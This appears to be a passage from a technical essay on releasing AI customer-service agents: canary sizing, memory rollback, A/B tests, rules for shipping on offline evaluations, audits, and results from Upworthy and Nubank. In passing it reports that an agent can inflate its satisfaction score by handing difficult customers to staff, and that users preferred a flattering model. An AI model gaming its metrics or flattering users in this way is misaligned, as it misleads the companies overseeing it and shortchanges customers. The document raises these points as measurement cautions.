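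A single occurrence is enough to act on when the failure should never happen, such as a refund to a stranger, but not when the baseline has the same failure. If the baseline loses track of the order in 0.1% of sessions and the candidate does so in 0.2%, the canary needs about 8,600 sessions for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That takes more than seven weeks at 5% of traffic, so a two-day canary that raises no alarm is weak evidence about rare failures.

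Releasing to a small share of customers is most useful when failures take time to notice. In Paul and Nandy's collection of incidents, plausible but wrong output went undetected for an average of 4.2 days. In that time, a fault in 1% of sessions would affect about 140 of the shop's customers after a full release and about seven in a 5% canary.

A canary's duration matters as well as its number of sessions. A canary that lasts one afternoon can't include customers who return the next day, so it would miss a fault like the one in resumed Claude Code sessions.

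### Memory, rollback and random assignment

Restoring the old prompt and code does not undo what the candidate did. Suppose the shop's candidate writes shorter summaries of conversations and leaves out promised delivery dates. After four days the shop goes back to the baseline, which reads those summaries and tells customers that nobody promised them a date. Restoring the memory from four days earlier would remove the bad summaries, but also the record of everything customers have said since.

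Lonkar recommends restoring a snapshot or using a reversible format change. The shop could also label each memory with the version that wrote it, keep the original conversations and rebuild the faulty summaries. Refunds and emails are harder to undo, because the shop can only ask for the money back or send a correction. A team should identify such irreversible actions before the canary starts.

Even a prepared rollback may fail. In the robot experiment, Qin and colleagues disturbed the sensors, movements or objects after a new version was active. Rollback restored a safe working state in about 80% of attempts. That rate applies only to the simulation, but it supports AWS's warning about teams that never rehearse.

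Memory also complicates random assignment. If the shop assigns each conversation separately, a customer may talk to the candidate on Monday and the baseline on Tuesday. The baseline then reads what the candidate saved to memory on Monday, so its result partly reflects the candidate. The shop should assign each customer to one version for the whole experiment. If the agent also has a memory that it builds from all customers' conversations, each version needs its own copy.

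Assigning customers rather than conversations reduces the effective amount of data, because one customer's conversations tend to have similar results. If customers average four conversations each and results within a customer have a correlation of 0.2, the test needs 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as many conversations. The effect of a memory change may grow as memories accumulate, so results from the first week can understate it.

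### What an A/B test estimates

An A/B test assigns customers at random, so other differences between large groups average out, and the difference in their results estimates the average effect of the change on real customers. Tools for these tests are becoming common. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reports that Datadog, a monitoring company, now lets developers compare agent versions on production traffic.

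A live test can't run the same customer conversation with both versions, so it loses the benefit of pairing. Detecting a three-point fall would take 2,900 conversations per version, or two days of the shop's traffic. Detecting a one-point fall would take about 26,000 per version, or 16 days. Both estimates are too low if many customers come back.

The result also depends on which outcome the company measures. Gupta and colleagues measure the self-service rate, which is the share of cases that customers complete without a human agent, and the transactional net promoter score, a satisfaction score. This score is the share of customers who would recommend the service minus the share who would warn others against it. The researchers point out that an agent can raise its satisfaction score by passing difficult customers to staff, which lowers the self-service rate. A company that looked only at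 satisfaction could mistake this for a better agent. Even using both measures, a company can miss harm that customers don't notice, as happened when users preferred OpenAI's flattering model.

### Predicting live effects from offline ones

Live tests take time and expose customers to mistakes, so a team would like to know when an offline result is enough. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that a release decision requires evidence that the offline effect of a change predicts its live effect. That evidence comes from a set of past changes, each with both an offline result and an A/B result. The usual evidence for an offline test, that its grader agrees with people about which replies are good or that its scores rank different models correctly, doesn't show this.

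The idea comes from medicine. A blood measurement may be higher in patients who live longer, yet a drug that raises it may not prolong life. The same could be true of an agent's politeness. Polite conversations may end well more often, but a prompt that makes every reply more polite may not help the agent resolve more problems.

Noise makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Schultzberg's example is a support agent whose live outcome is the share of problems solved without a transfer to staff or a repeat contact within seven days. Across its past changes, the true offline effects have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and each offline test has a standard error of 1 point. The true live effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and each A/B test has a standard error of 0.3. The squared correlation, the share of variation in live effects that offline effects can predict,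 is 0.6 for the true effects. For the measured ones it is

0.6 × 2² / (2² + 1²) × 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24.

A team that calculated 0.24 from its records might wrongly give up on a useful offline test. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known noise variances before calculating the correlation. The correction needs a lot of data. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true correlation of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation, the corrected estimate was still typically off by 0.17.

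### A rule for skipping the live test

Under Schultzberg's rule, a team ships a change without a live test if the chance that it has no live benefit or does harm is at most 10%. The team drops the change if the chance that it helps is at most 10%, and runs an A/B test in all other cases.

In the example, the average change gains 0.5 points offline and 0.05 points live. After allowing for noise in the new offline test, each further point offline predicts 0.093 points live. A change that gains 2.94 points offline therefore has a predicted live effect of

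0.05 + 0.093 × (2.94 − 0.5) = 0.28 points.

The true live effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. If the effect follows a bell curve, it has a 10% chance of being zero or negative, so 2.94 is the limit for shipping. The same calculation gives the lower limit.

| Offline effect | Decision | Share of changes |
|---|---|---|
| +2.94 points or more | Ship | 14% |
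| Between −3.02 and +2.94 | A/B test | 80% |
| −3.02 points or less | Stop | 6% |

Even with this fairly strong relationship, four in five changes still need a live test. The shop would do worse because its comparison on 200 tasks had a standard error of 2.3 points rather than 1. This raises the threshold for shipping to about 6.1 points, which only about 3% of changes would reach.

The rule also requires data from past changes of the same kind. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, offline effects predicted live effects well for one kind of change (a squared correlation of 0.72) and hardly at all for another (0.02). Pooling the two gave 0.27, which is inaccurate for both kinds. A rule based on the pooled data was meant to keep mistakes below 5%, but among shipped changes of the second kind, 10.6% were mistakes. A team that has mostly tested prompt edits therefore can't rely on those results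 to judge a new model.

Few companies have enough past changes to use this rule. An A/B test as precise as those in the example would take the shop about 93,000 conversations, nearly a month of its traffic, so running 200 in a row would take more than 15 years. Large companies can run many tests at once, but they have the least need to skip one. The rule also covers only whether the average effect is positive. A shipped change could still cause a rare and serious failure, so the shop would need its hard limits and canary in any case.

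### Random audits

Once a team adopts the rule, changes with large offline gains no longer go through A/B tests, so the team stops learning whether such gains still help customers. The gains may stop helping if developers have tuned their prompts to the offline tasks, or if customers have started asking different questions. Schultzberg proves that the remaining A/B tests cannot reveal this failure, because they cover only changes with middling offline results.

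The remedy is to take a random sample of the changes that the rule would ship and run A/B tests on them anyway. The sample has to be random because developers would otherwise tend to test the changes they already doubted.

Audits can be slow to reveal a problem. In the example, changes shipped under the rule improve the live outcome by 0.38 points on average. If offline results stopped predicting anything, that average would fall to 0.05. A single A/B test is too noisy to show the difference, so a team would need about nine audits for an 80% chance of noticing it. If the team audits one in five of the changes it would ship, nine audits require about 45 of those changes. Only 14% of changes qualify for shipping, so reaching 45 would take about 330 changes in all. Auditing every change that qualifies at first, and fewer later, would be safer.

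### What 183 headline experiments showed

Schultzberg tried the method on 183 experiments in public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. An LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, on a scale from 0 to 100. The live outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

Both measurements were fairly precise, so noise would have reduced the squared correlation by only about a third. Corrected for noise, it was still just 0.023. The rule required a gain of 134 points to ship a change, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes went to an A/B test.

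This is a sensible response to an uninformative offline test, but it is weak evidence about agents. A headline is one line of text with one immediate outcome, while an agent holds a conversation, uses tools and changes records, so its offline results can go wrong in more ways. On the other hand, the judge scored clarity when the outcome was clicks, and a headline can attract clicks by withholding the point. An offline test of whether the shop's agent solved the problem is much closer to what the shop wants to know. Offline tests could therefore predict live results better or worse for agents than for headlines, and only paired offline and live results from agents can show which.

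### Offline and live results at Nubank

The most relevant company data come from Nubank, where Gupta and colleagues compared successive versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. They used LLM judges to measure how often each version failed offline, and live A/B tests to measure satisfaction and self-service. Two versions that cut offline failures by roughly 20 to 25 points had the largest gains in satisfaction, about 37 points. Another version hardly improved either offline or in the live tests.

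This result is encouraging, but the differences were easier to predict than those in an ordinary release. Every change was measured against a first version that could only search the knowledge base and transfer customers to staff. Later versions could also track cards and order replacements, so they could be expected to do better both offline and live. A team choosing between two recent versions needs to predict a much smaller difference. The researchers also dropped versions with poor offline scores, so nobody knows how many of them would have pleased customers.

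Results from Nubank's other agents suggest that the relationship varies widely. The changes are in percentage points.

| Agent | Fall in offline failures | Gain in satisfaction | Gain in self-service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | about 20 to 25 | 37 | 29 |
| Debt management | 3.5 | 40 | 2.9 |
| Credit limits | 15.0 and 11.3 on two measures | 4.5 | 7.5 |

The debt agent gained about 11 points of satisfaction for each point of offline improvement, and the credit-limit agent gained at most 0.4. The agents had different judges and baselines, so the ratios are not strictly comparable. Still, a rule fitted to one agent would have given very inaccurate predictions for the other, which supports Schultzberg's warning about pooling.

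In the later study, Alcobaça and colleagues compared simulated and real conversations for four versions of the card-delivery agent. The failure scores from the two sets had a correlation of 0.74, and the same versions ranked best and worst in both. With only four versions, chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero 26% of the time. The same judges scored both sets, so this result tests how well the simulated customers stand in for real ones, not whether the scores are linked to satisfaction. The simulated customers wrote much more than real ones. Only 22% of them wrote 50 words or fewer in a conversation, compared with 89% of real customers.

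The study also reports two A/B tests. In the first, a new card-management agent raised satisfaction by 36.7 points and self-service by 4.9 points over the older card-delivery agent. But the offline test had compared versions of the new agent with one another, so the offline and A/B results are for different changes.

The second test is closer to an ordinary component change. The researchers tried 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose the open model Qwen3.5-122B to replace GPT-5.2. Offline, the new model left fewer conversations incomplete (22.6% against 37.6%) but failed far more often at retrieving a card's status (35.2% against 2.4%). The team revised the prompt to reduce those failures before going live. Self-service then rose by 8.8 points (interval 8.0 to 9.7), while satisfaction changed by −1.2 points (−4.0 to 1.6), so a fall of up to four points remains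 possible. A rule that automatically rejected any model that did much worse on one offline measure would have ruled this one out.
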